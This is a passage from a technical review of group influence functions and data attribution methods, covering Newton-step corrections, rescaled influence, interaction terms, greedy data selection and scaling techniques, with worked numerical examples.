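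The Newton step includes this dependence by replacing the separate divisions with a matrix inverse, $(I-K)^{-1}$. The diagonal entries of $K$ are the members' leverages, and the off-diagonal entries are their cross-leverages, which measure how much pairs of examples overlap. Rescaling sets the off-diagonal entries to zero.

Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting gap between rescaled influence and the Newton step. Their bound covers groups of up to $1/(2\delta C_R)$ examples, where $\delta$ is the largest overlap between any two examples and $C_R$ is the largest value of $1/(1-h_i)$. For the duplicates, that limit is 0.55, so the bound doesn't cover even one example.

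Ordinary data can be much more favourable. In a linear regression with $d$ features drawn independently from a normal distribution, overlaps are small, and rescaled influence stays close to the Newton step for groups of well below $n/\sqrt d$ examples. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, that is well below 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions would apply to groups of up to about $n/d^2$ examples, or one example here.

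Rubinstein and Hopkins also checked the method against retraining, using logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. For the images and sounds, the features came from pretrained networks. The models had 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. One model, which separates photographs of dogs from fish, had more parameters than examples. The removed groups made up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Some were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and others were examples with high influence scores.

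On all five datasets, rescaled influence came much closer to the retrained results than the plain sum, and it usually agreed with the Newton step. The two influence estimates were similar when a dataset had many more examples than features, or when a strong penalty supplied much of the curvature. Visible errors remained on the sound recordings and on small subsets of a film review dataset.

These results help explain why the plain sum often ranks groups correctly but gets the size of their effects wrong. When most examples have similar leverage, every score is too small by roughly the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but it may change if leverages differ a lot. On photographs of cats and dogs, the plain sum ranked groups incorrectly because it underestimated their effects by different amounts depending on how they were chosen, while rescaled influence remained accurate.

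High leverage matters when looking for planted data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image to the training set with the wrong label, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. Influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and rescaled influence came much closer. This follows from the formula, since the plain score is ten times too small for an example with a leverage of 0.9. But an attacker could add the image twice, which would recreate the duplicates problem, and they do not expect their method to be a secure defence.

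### How the errors grow with the group and the model

A low error in a few experiments is not enough to predict the error for a larger model or group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derive how the errors scale and explain when a Newton step is worth the extra computation.

Earlier proofs required the loss to have a positive minimum curvature across all parameter values. Logistic regression fails this condition because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters become extreme. Adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ guarantees a minimum curvature, but the error bounds then grow with $1/\lambda^3$. The penalties that work best for prediction shrink as the dataset grows, so these bounds get worse with more data, even though the actual error shrinks.

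The new theorem needs enough curvature only near the point where the Newton step lands. In the ten-label example with one yes removed, the slope of the remaining loss after the first step is 0.129, not zero. The curvature is at least 0.87 within a distance of 0.16 from the landing point, so the slope must reach zero within $0.129/0.87$, or about 0.148. The true minimum is 0.138 away. If both yes labels are removed, the curvature falls too fast for any distance to satisfy the condition. The theorem then gives no guarantee, which is correct because the remaining loss has no minimum.

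For concrete rates, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features. They assume that $n$ is much larger than both $k^2$ and $d^2$, where $k$ is the number of removed examples and $d$ the number of parameters. The entries below give the size of the difference between two parameter estimates, multiplied by $n^2$ and without constants or logarithmic factors:

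| Difference | Random groups | Worst group of size $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newton step and retraining | $kd$ | $k^2+kd$ |
| Influence and Newton step | $k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}$ | $k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}$ |
| Rescaled influence and Newton step | at most $kd+k^{3/2}d^{1/2}$ | at most $k^2+kd$ |

For a model with 100 parameters, the gap between influence and the Newton step is about ten times the Newton step's own error when one random example is removed, but the two are of the same order when 100 are removed. For the worst possible groups, the Newton step is clearly more accurate than influence only if the group has far fewer members than the model has parameters. Once the group is larger than the number of parameters, both errors grow with the square of the group's size, $k^2$.

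Rescaled influence is accurate on the worst groups but less accurate on large random ones. Leverage adjusts only for the curvature lost by removing one example, while a large random group removes a share of the total curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$ and call the result doubly rescaled influence. For random groups, this reduces the difference from the Newton step to at most $kd/n^2$, the same order as the Newton step's own error.

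They tested it on random groups, with a synthetic dataset of 65,536 examples and 512 features and with the film reviews. In both cases the Newton step and doubly rescaled influence were substantially more accurate than the other two, especially for large groups. The worked examples show where it helps:

| Estimate | Both 10s removed | Both 10s and three 0s removed | Both duplicates removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
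| Influence | −1.6 | −1 | −0.045 |
| Rescaled influence | −1.778 | −1.111 | −0.087 |
| Doubly rescaled influence | −2.222 | −2.222 | −0.087 |
| Second-order influence | −2 | −2 | −0.089 |
| Newton step | −2 | −2 | −0.952 |
| Retraining | −2 | −2 | −0.952 |

For the duplicates, the doubly rescaled and second-order figures assume a large dataset whose other examples do not affect the slope. For the ten numbers, the doubly rescaled estimates overshoot because the leverage already accounts for the loss of one example, though this matters little with thousands of examples. The factor $n/(n-k)$ depends only on how many examples are removed, so multiplying every score by it cannot change the order of groups of the same size and does not help with duplicates.

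For neural networks, the theorem can show only that the remaining loss has a local minimum near the Newton step, not that retraining would end up there. The bounds also limit only the length of the parameter error, not its direction, and a target may be insensitive to an error in one direction but very sensitive to an error in another.

### Giving clusters their own weights

A group can contain members that need very different corrections. Choi and colleagues start from a geometric description of how the plain sum treats such a group. For a group with $m$ members, the plain sum is the average of $m$ shifts, one for each member. Each is the shift that an influence function would predict for removing $m$ copies of that member. For one 10 and four 0s from the ten numbers, the shifts are $-4$ for the 10 and $+1$ for each 0, so their average is 0.

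Choi and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the simplified problem behind the influence estimate is to find the point with the smallest average squared distance to the group members' separate responses. The damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ sets how much a distance counts in each direction. The plain sum is therefore the centre of these responses, and their spread around it is the group's Bregman information.

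For a single target, this is the half-variance of the members' scores described earlier. Choi and colleagues also measured the spread over all parameters at once, but this tracked the plain sum's error less closely. With random groups of 1% of the data, its median rank correlation with the squared error of the plain sum was 0.76 for logistic regression and 0.56 for a multilayer perceptron, both more than 0.1 below the single-target version.

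The correction has three steps:

1. Divide the group into a few clusters of members with similar gradients.
2. Compute the influence shift of each cluster, $\Delta_r$. These shifts add up to the plain estimate.
3. Replace their sum by a weighted sum, $\sum_r\alpha_r\Delta_r$, and choose the weights $\alpha_r$ so that the shift $\Delta$ minimizes

$$\frac12\,\Delta^\top\Big(G-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}G_i\Big)\Delta-\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta$$

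Here $G_i$ is example $i$'s Gauss-Newton matrix, so the first bracket is the curvature without the group. If $\Delta$ could be any shift, the minimizer would be a Newton step with Gauss-Newton curvature. Restricting $\Delta$ to combinations of a few cluster shifts makes the problem much smaller, with only two weights to find when there are two clusters.

With a single cluster, the method can only rescale the plain estimate, so it cannot correct an estimate of zero. In the earlier model with two slopes whose target is their sum, the group contained the two duplicates, with a combined score of $-0.045$, and a third example with a score of $+0.045$. These scores cancel, so the estimate is zero at any scale, but removing the group changes the target by $-0.907$. With two clusters, one for the duplicates and one for the third example, the duplicates get a weight of 21 and the third example gets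 a weight close to 1. The estimate becomes $-0.952+0.045=-0.907$.

Choi and colleagues tested the correction on random groups. These are the median values of $R^2$:

| Model and share removed | Plain sum | One weight | Two clusters | Unrestricted shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
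| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 photographs, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

The second cluster accounts for most of the improvement on dogs and fish but little of it in the two neural networks, where most of the improvement comes from rescaling the whole estimate by a single weight. If all examples were alike, the weight for removing 1% of the data would be only about 1.01, which would not change ResNet9's $R^2$ much. The removed examples therefore probably contribute much more than 1% of the curvature in the direction of their combined shift, which would be the group counterpart of high leverage.

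Rankings hardly improved, as they were already good. For ResNet9, the median rank correlation was 0.986 with the plain sum and 0.989 with two clusters. Adding more clusters continued to improve the estimated sizes of the effects. With ten clusters, $R^2$ on dogs and fish reached 0.983, close to the unrestricted result.

All these tests compared the estimates with the PBRF rather than with retraining. The correction minimizes an approximation to the PBRF's objective, so the higher $R^2$ shows that it solves that problem more accurately, not that it better predicts what a newly trained network would do. Random groups also rarely contain the overlapping examples for which separate weights should matter most.

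Like the Newton step, the correction must be recalculated for every group, but the same weights work for all targets. Dividing the group into clusters can be the slowest part. When Choi and colleagues used $G$ to measure distances between gradients, clustering 1% of MNIST took a median of 59.4 seconds. With ordinary distances, it took 0.28 seconds, and the final estimates were almost equally accurate in the settings where they compared the two.

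Leaving out the effect of each cluster's curvature on the other cluster's shift cut the time for the curvature calculation from 0.19 to 0.10 seconds and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But with 30% of MNIST removed, this simplification gave an $R^2$ of 0.962, slightly below the 0.964 from a single weight, and with ten clusters $R^2$ fell to 0.953.

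## How can the estimate include interactions in the target?

The corrections in the previous section improve the estimated shift in the parameters, but they still multiply it by the target's slope. This treats the target as linear, but most targets are losses, which curve. Heo and colleagues instead keep the uncorrected influence shift and include the target's curvature, which adds a term for every pair of examples in the group.

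### From a straight line to a curve

Let $u_i=H^{-1}g_i$ be example $i$'s gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these vectors over the group. The influence estimate of the shift after removing $S$ is then $\frac1n u_S$. By a second-order Taylor expansion, a small shift $\Delta$ changes the target by about

$$\nabla f^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_f\,\Delta$$

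where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target at $\hat\theta$. (The training loss has its own Hessian, $H$.) Substituting the influence shift gives the interaction-aware estimate:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac1{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\kappa_{ij},\qquad \kappa_{ij}=u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

The first term is the plain sum. In the double sum, each pair of different examples appears twice, so it contributes $\kappa_{ij}/n^2$. Each example appears once paired with itself and contributes $\kappa_{ii}/(2n^2)$. These self terms improve the single scores, so only the pairs of different examples are strictly interactions.

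Adding the group instead of removing it reverses the shift. This changes the sign of the first term but not of the second, because the second term is quadratic in the shift.

Take the ten numbers again, eight 0s and two 10s, and the query at 0, whose loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$. At $\hat\theta=2$ this loss has a slope of 2 and a curvature of 1. Since $H=1$, $u$ is $-8$ for each 10 and $+2$ for each 0. The estimate for removing both 10s is

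$$\tfrac1{10}\times2\times(-16)+\tfrac1{200}\times(-16)^2=-3.2+1.28=-1.92$$

The actual change is $-2$. Half of the 1.28 comes from the two self terms and half from the pair.

A Newton step gives the exact shift, $-2$, but multiplying it by the slope gives $-4$, which is further from the truth than the plain sum. The plain sum is closer because its two errors partly cancel. Its shift is too short, and its straight line keeps falling where the real loss flattens out. Correcting only the shift leaves the straight-line error with nothing to offset it. The weighted clusters of Choi and colleagues also give $-4$, because they use a linear approximation of the target too. Using the Newton shift in both terms gives $-4+2=-2$.

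| Estimate for removing both 10s | Loss at 0 | Loss at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence shift, linear target (plain sum) | −3.2 | +12.8 |
| Newton shift, linear target | −4 | +16 |
| Influence shift, curved target | −1.92 | +14.08 |
| Newton shift, curved target | −2 | +18 |
| Actual change | −2 | +18 |

For the query at 10, correcting the shift helps more than correcting the target, because that query's slope is four times as steep and magnifies any error in the shift.

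The earlier figures $-1.92$ and $+14.08$ came from a remedy that Koh and colleagues suggested, which is to estimate the new parameters and then compute the loss there. This method and the expansion agree whenever the target is quadratic. For other targets, computing the loss directly avoids the expansion's error. The expansion is useful because it splits into terms for pairs of examples, so one can see which examples overlap and update a group's score as members join.

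### Why labels matter

When the target is a loss that curves upwards, $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive if two examples move the parameters in similar directions and negative if they move them in opposite directions. The target's curvature determines the weight of each direction. A positive value makes the pair redundant, so adding two helpful examples lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, and removing them raises it by more. A negative value makes the pair complementary.

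Heo and colleagues work this out for logistic regression with two classes. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of class 1 for example $i$, $y_i$ its label (0 or 1) and $x_i$ its features. The gradient of its loss is $(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$, so

$$\kappa_{ij}=(p_i-y_i)(p_j-y_j)\;x_i^\top M\,x_j,\qquad M=H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}$$

The factor $x_i^\top M x_j$ measures how similar the two examples' features are. The other two factors are prediction errors, which are negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for examples labelled 0. Similar examples therefore have a positive $\kappa$ if their labels agree and a negative $\kappa$ if their labels differ.

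Suppose the model gives two nearly identical examples a probability of 0.7. If both have label 1, the product of their errors is $(-0.3)^2=0.09$. If one has label 1 and the other has label 0, the product is $-0.3\times0.7=-0.21$. If both have label 0, the product is $0.7^2=0.49$. Examples that the model predicts confidently and correctly have errors close to zero, so their estimated interactions are small.

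Two similar examples with different labels are "complementary" here only in the sense that they push the parameters in opposite directions, so the parameters move less when both are included. Such a pair can be useful near the boundary between two classes, but the formula gives the same negative value when one of the labels is wrong. In that case, only the first-order term can show that the mislabelled example does harm.

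The same factorization holds for neural networks, with the derivatives of the network's outputs in place of the features. With many classes, the two effects differ in size. If a ten-class model gives every correct class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, the product of the errors is 0.011 for two examples of the same class and $-0.0012$ for two of different classes. The sign rule also assumes that the target has no downward curvature, but a network's loss can curve downward.

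Heo and colleagues averaged $\kappa$ for each pair of classes in three image classifiers, including a ResNet-9 trained on photographs. The averages were highest within a single class and lowest between different classes whose images look alike.

### Interactions that the pair term misses

Examples also interact because removing one changes how far removing another moves the parameters. The pair term leaves this out because it adds up shifts that are all computed with the full-data Hessian. If the target is the mean itself, $H_f$ is zero and so is every $\kappa$, yet removing both 10s produces an interaction of $-0.222$.

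This table compares the estimated interaction, $\kappa_{ij}/n^2$, with the actual one. Both queries have a curvature of 1, so the estimate is the same for both:

| Pair removed | Estimated | Actual, loss at 0 | Actual, loss at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both 10s | +0.64 | +0.765 | +2.988 |
| a 10 and a 0 | −0.16 | −0.305 | +0.528 |
| two 0s | +0.04 | +0.187 | −0.369 |

For the query at 0, the signs are right but the sizes are too small. For the query at 10, two of the three signs are wrong because the steep slope makes the omitted part of the interaction larger than the part the formula includes.

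Duplicates also remain a problem. If the target is the loss on a query at $x=1$, $y=1$, removing the two identical training points there raises it by 0.499. The plain sum predicts an increase of 0.0022, and the interaction-aware estimate predicts 0.0032. The influence shift is 21 times too small, and since it enters the quadratic term twice, that term is 441 times too small.

### Comparison with retraining

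Heo and colleagues tested the estimator on groups of similar examples, which are harder than the random groups in most earlier tests on neural networks. They picked a training example at random and added the examples for which the model's outputs were closest to its outputs for that one. Each group had 400 members, or 100 for one small dataset, and there were 50 groups for each of six combinations of model and data:

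- logistic regression on handwritten digits
- a multilayer perceptron on handwritten digits
- the same type of network on small clothing images
- the same type of network on the strength of concrete
- the same type of network on Parkinson's disease symptoms
- a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs

For every group, they retrained the model from scratch without that group and measured the change in average test loss. All groups in a setting had the same size, so an estimator could not do well just by ranking large groups above small ones.

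The plain sum's rank correlation with the retrained results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder tasks. Adding the quadratic term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, with a gain of up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, whose group scores are also sums, did about as well as the plain sum. Heo and colleagues report only rank correlations, which don't measure whether the estimated changes were the right size.

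The choice of target may explain part of this gain. Training has already brought the average loss close to a minimum, where the slope is small and curvature matters more. In the extreme case, the target is the average loss on the training data, whose slope at $\hat\theta$ is exactly zero, so the plain sum predicts no change for any group. For the ten numbers, removing both 10s raises that loss by 2, and the quadratic term predicts 1.28. The gain could be smaller for a single misclassified query with a steep slope.

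Heo and colleagues also tried Basu and colleagues' correction to the shift. Adding it to the plain sum gave unstable results. Adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to an ill-conditioned expansion of the shift, in which small errors in the inputs can cause large errors in the result. The correction applies the inverse Hessian a second time, which can magnify errors in directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

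Even an accurate correction to the shift has to be included in both the linear and quadratic terms. In the ten-number example, the influence shift is 0.4 too short. Multiplying the missing $-0.4$ by the slope and adding the result to the uncorrected estimate of $-1.92$ gives $-2.72$, which is worse than no correction. Getting the exact answer also requires using the longer shift in the quadratic term.

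### How much of the gain comes from pairs?

Heo and colleagues do not report separate results for the self terms and the pairs. *GRASP* does so for a related estimator, which replaces the target's curvature matrix with a single penalty on the squared length of the combined update. In practice it uses compressed features of each text and sets the weights of its terms on separate development tasks. The test involved retraining a language model with 50 million parameters on different subsets of a web corpus. These are the average rank correlations over five benchmarks:

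| Terms in the estimate | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Single scores | 0.086 |
| Single scores and self terms | 0.187 |
| Pairs only | 0.246 |
| Pair values shuffled among the pairs | 0.237 |
| Full estimate | 0.360 |

Self terms alone account for over a third of the improvement. Shuffling keeps the same pair values but assigns them to the wrong pairs. This worsens the result by 0.123, so it matters which examples overlap.

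Pairs matter less when little data is missing, because if a random share $q$ of the data is missing, the self terms grow with $q$ but the pair terms grow with $q^2$. On a benchmark of science questions, single scores reached 0.285 and the full estimate reached 0.503 when each subset kept half of the data. Both reached 0.210 when each subset kept 99%.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) had already applied a second-order expansion to single training steps. The parameter shift in one step is exactly the learning rate times the sum of the gradients, so the method needs no inverse Hessian. For GPT-2, the relative error in the predicted change in loss was generally below 10% using the slope alone and below 4% when the curvature was included.

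They then split each pair's interaction equally between its two members and add up the results over the whole run, so near-copies lower each other's value. But each example again gets a single number, which stays the same whatever group someone later chooses. That number also measures what happened in one run, whereas Heo and colleagues estimate what retraining would do.

### Choosing examples one at a time

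The pair term leads to a simple way to select data. Suppose the set $S$ has already been chosen and the aim is to lower a loss. The estimated change from also adding example $j$ is its *marginal score*:

$$m(j\mid S)=-\frac1n\nabla f^\top u_j+\frac1{n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_j+\frac1{2n^2}\,u_j^\top H_f\,u_j$$

The middle term is the candidate's interaction with everything in $S$. Heo and colleagues' algorithm is *greedy*, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

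1. Compute $u_j$, $H_fu_j$ and the first and last terms of the score once for every candidate.
2. Add the candidate with the lowest marginal score to $S$.
3. Add its vector $u_j$ to the running total $u_S$, update the middle term for the remaining candidates, and return to step 2.

The running total avoids comparing every candidate with each earlier pick. If the vectors have length $d$, choosing $K$ examples from $P$ candidates takes on the order of $KPd$ operations. Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000, which takes about 3.7 billion inner products. The greedy step added roughly 50 seconds per target. Computing the compressed gradients took 22 GPU-hours, but they only had to be computed once for all targets.

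Earlier work used a similar rule to choose examples for training batches. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes GREATS, which repeatedly adds the example with the largest estimated gain. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), this estimate comes from a second-order expansion that uses the Hessian of the validation loss. GREATS estimates the gain from only the next training step.

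The ten numbers show how the marginal scores change. Let the target be the average loss on the queries at 0 and 10, which is lowest at an estimate of 5, and let the pool contain plenty of further 0s and 10s:

| Already added | Score of another 10 | Score of another 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | −2.08 | +0.62 |
| one 10 | −1.44 | +0.46 |
| two 10s | −0.80 | +0.30 |
| three 10s | −0.16 | +0.14 |
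| four 10s | +0.48 | −0.02 |

The first-order score of a 10 is always $-2.4$, so top-k selection would keep adding 10s. The greedy rule switches to a 0 on the fifth pick because the estimated mean after adding four 10s is 5.2.

However, the switch comes too early. Four extra 10s actually raise the mean to only 4.29, because each added number also adds curvature that the fixed Hessian leaves out. The best fifth pick is another 10, and a sixth 10 would bring the mean to exactly 5.

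Greedy selection can fail even when every score is exact. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target loss has a slope of $(-1,0)$ and a curvature of 1 in every direction. Adding example A moves the parameters by $(0.5,2)$, B by $(0.5,-2)$ and C by $(0.1,0)$. A and B together lower the loss by 0.5 because their movements in the second parameter cancel. But each alone raises it by 1.625, while C alone lowers it by 0.095. A greedy algorithm picking two examples therefore starts with C, and adding either A or B then leaves the loss 1.58 above its starting value.

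Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no guarantee of finding a near-optimal set. Standard guarantees for greedy methods require diminishing returns, meaning that an example never becomes more valuable as the set grows. *GRASP* proves this property for its own estimator only when no two examples have opposing updates. Complementary pairs like A and B violate that condition.

The expansion is reliable only for moderate shifts. Suppose a model gives a correct yes answer a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61, its slope with respect to the log-odds is $-0.8$, and its curvature is 0.16. Raising the log-odds by 10 would almost eliminate the loss, but the quadratic estimate of the change is $-8+8=0$, because the parabola turns upwards again where the real loss flattens out.

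In neural networks, both curvature matrices are also approximations. Heo and colleagues used EK-FAC with damping for the training loss, and for the small networks they ignored part of the target's curvature. The rank correlations barely changed when they varied the damping between 0.005 and 0.1 for a perceptron on two image datasets, so the ranking results, at least, did not depend on one particular damping value.

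The marginal score is also slightly mismatched to data selection, because it estimates the effect of adding examples to the data the current model was trained on. In the language-model experiments, Heo and colleagues computed the scores after a short warm-up on random data, but then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the selected examples alone.

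## How can group influence be computed for large models and many groups?

Even the plain sum, without the corrections from the last two sections, takes a lot of computation for a large model. Some researchers reduce the computation by sharing work between examples, groups or queries. Others learn the effects of training data from many actual training runs. Nearly all of these methods still give each example one fixed score and add up the scores, so they speed up the estimate but don't represent interactions between examples.

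### Where the time and memory go

Estimating influence requires the gradient of every training example, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. It also requires multiplying the inverse Hessian by a vector (a *solve*), usually once per query. According to *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), each solve with Koh and Liang's iterative method takes on the order of $rbp$ operations, where $r$ is the number of iterations, $b$ is the batch size, and $p$ is the number of model parameters.

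EK-FAC avoids the iterations, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that its scores correlate only modestly with the true effects and tend to do poorly on networks with convolutional layers. The paper's proposed method, ASTRA, uses some iterations, so each solve takes longer than with EK-FAC.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many parameter settings near the trained model and measure the covariance between the loss on a training example and the target across those samples. The method captures higher-order interactions among parameters, but not interactions among training examples. Because covariances add, a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores.

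Memory is the other constraint. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), one gradient has 42 million entries and takes 160 megabytes, so 100,000 of them would need 16 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, in a way that roughly preserves dot products, reduces this to 26 gigabytes. Someone who knows all the queries in advance can avoid storing the gradients by computing each one's dot products immediately and then discarding it, but must recompute every gradient for a new query.

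In the influence formula, $\frac1n\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, the linear solve with $H$ can be applied to either the query gradient $\nabla f$ or the group's summed gradient. Solving for the query gives a vector that can be reused for every example and group, while solving for the group gives a parameter shift that can be reused for every query. The number of solves therefore need not exceed the smaller of the number of queries and the number of groups.

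Suppose there are a million training examples, which could form 1,000 fixed groups, and 200 queries:

| What the user wants | Training gradients | Solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any group's effect on each query | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 fixed groups' effects on each query | 1,000 summed gradients | 200 |
| any group's effect on the average query | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 fixed groups' effects on the average query | 1,000 summed gradients | 1 |

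Fixing the groups reduces the computation and storage needed for gradients, and combining the queries reduces the number of solves. Both can hide opposite effects that cancel out, as in the earlier examples.

### Scoring fixed groups

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, fix the groups in advance. Earlier work on group influence computed each member's score and then added the scores up, which saves no computation. Ley and colleagues instead add up the members' losses and run a single backward pass, which gives the group's summed gradient. They found that this takes about as long as computing one example's gradient if the group fits into one batch on the GPU. If at most $b$ examples fit, the speed-up levels off at a factor of roughly $b$.

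They adapt three methods:

- For influence functions, the summed gradient takes the place of the members' separate gradients. The result is exactly the plain sum.
- For TracIn, which uses gradients without a Hessian, the group's score is again exactly the sum of its members' scores.
- TRAK approximates the Hessian by a sum of outer products, $\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$. Ley and colleagues replace each $g_i$ with the summed gradient of a whole group, which changes the matrix.

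Grouping examples can leave TRAK's matrix without an inverse. If the ten numbers from earlier are divided into two groups, each with one 10 and four 0s, the gradients in each group sum to zero, so the grouped matrix is zero. The separate gradients give $2\times64+8\times4=160$. If the examples within each group have the same gradient, the matrix is only too large by a factor of the group's size, which does not affect the ranking of equally large groups. The groups should therefore contain examples with similar gradients.

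Ley and colleagues call the target a *property function*, which can be a measure, such as fairness, that cannot be written as a sum over predictions.

One study compared random groups with clusters based on raw features, on the model's internal representations, and on gradients with respect to the activations just before the output layer. The gradient clusters worked best. Members of the most important random groups of 64 were split about evenly between positive and negative individual scores, while every member of the most important gradient cluster of that size had a positive score.

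One experiment tested whether the scores could find deliberately mislabelled examples. The accuracy figures below measure how early the wrong labels turn up when someone checks the lowest-scoring groups first, and 0.5 is the result of checking at random:

| Data and method | Accuracy, single examples | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 | Time, single examples | Time, groups of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
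| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 558 s | 24 s |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.529 | 208 s | 6 s |
| Question answering, influence with $\sum g_ig_i^\top$ | 0.667 | 0.605 | 0.508 | 2,207 s | 135 s |
| CIFAR-10, influence with iterative solver | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 835 s | 447 s |

The first three rows have speed-ups of 16 to 37 times, within the range of 10 to 50 that Ley and colleagues report overall. The iterative solver speeds up by less than a factor of two because grouping doesn't shorten the solve. Groups of 256 did no harm on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST and question answering they were almost useless for finding wrong labels.

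TRAK stayed close to 0.5 on every dataset in this comparison, with or without groups. Ley and colleagues suggest that ten models were too few to average over. They also compressed each gradient to between 16 and 64 numbers, which may have removed much of the information.

Scoring examples in large groups worked better than scoring them individually for removing unhelpful data. After the 75% of CIFAR-10 with the lowest TracIn scores was removed, accuracy was 87.5% with groups of 1,024 and 74.4% with individual scores. But individual scores may be a poor baseline. On a credit dataset with two classes, pruning 75% of the data by individual TracIn scores reduced accuracy to 47.9%, which is worse than guessing. A comparison with random pruning would show whether grouping helps identify useless data or just prevents such a lopsided selection.

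None of these adapted methods accounts for interactions. Ley and colleagues also define a version that retrains the model without each group in turn. It takes $k+1$ training runs for $k$ groups and includes interactions within each group, but adding the results for two groups would still leave out the interactions between them.

### Reusing solves for overlapping groups

Fixed groups don't help someone who wants to score many overlapping sets, or sets that cut across the groups. Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, handle such sets by caching solves for clusters:

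1. Cluster the training examples by the similarity of their gradients.
2. For each cluster $c$, compute the average gradient $\bar g_c$ and solve for $r_c=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\bar g_c$.
3. Store these answers.
4. For any set $S$, count its members in each cluster, $n_c(S)$, and compute $\sum_c n_c(S)\,r_c$.

The last step approximates $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, the usual influence shift apart from the factor $1/n$. According to the lay summary of *Clustered Influence Functions*, each additional set then takes only milliseconds to process.

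The error has two sources. The solver's answers may be inexact, which a stricter solver can fix. The method also replaces each member's gradient with its cluster's average, and smaller clusters reduce the resulting error. Suppose one cluster contains a 10 and four 0s from the ten numbers, so its average gradient is zero. The estimate for removing the whole cluster is 0, the same as the plain sum, but the estimate for removing only the 10 is also 0 instead of $-0.8$. The differences between members' gradients and their cluster averages partly cancel in random sets, but they add up in a set chosen for its extreme members.

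Badó and Fenech timed the method on 150 subsets of CIFAR-10 in a cross-validation workload:

| Network | Separate solves | With the cache | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.75 |

The correlations appear to measure agreement with the separately solved influence estimates, which the method is meant to approximate, and not with retraining.

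For ResNet-18, 50 clusters raised the correlation to 0.94. If each solve took half an hour, as in the separate runs, 50 clusters would take about 25 hours, so the speed-up for 150 sets would be only threefold. The speed-up would be much larger for thousands of sets, because the number of cached solves stays the same.

The cache is most useful when there are also many targets. With one fixed target, a single solve on the query side is enough to score every possible set. In cross-validation, however, each run usually has its own target, the loss on the held-out examples.

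The method only speeds up the summing of individual influences, since even a perfect cache would give the same sum. But the cached results combine into a full parameter shift, which one could insert into the quadratic formula from the previous section to include interactions in the target.

### Fitting scores to many training runs

*Datamodels* replace the influence formula with a regression on the results of actual training. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, build one in four steps:

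1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example with half the examples in each.
2. Train a new network on each subset.
3. Record each network's output on the query. They use the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

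The fit includes a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. A fit to 300,000 networks without the penalty predicted new results less accurately than a fit to 10,000 networks with it.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours. The same networks can be used for every query, so the compute per query is reasonable when spread over 10,000 test images. But the approach is infeasible for a large model that takes days to train even once.

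The fitted scores predict the effects of retraining well. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen by influence, by similarity to a query or by the datamodel, and retrained. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a satellite image dataset. The removed sets were much less random than those used to fit the datamodel, but their wide range of sizes made their effects easier to rank.

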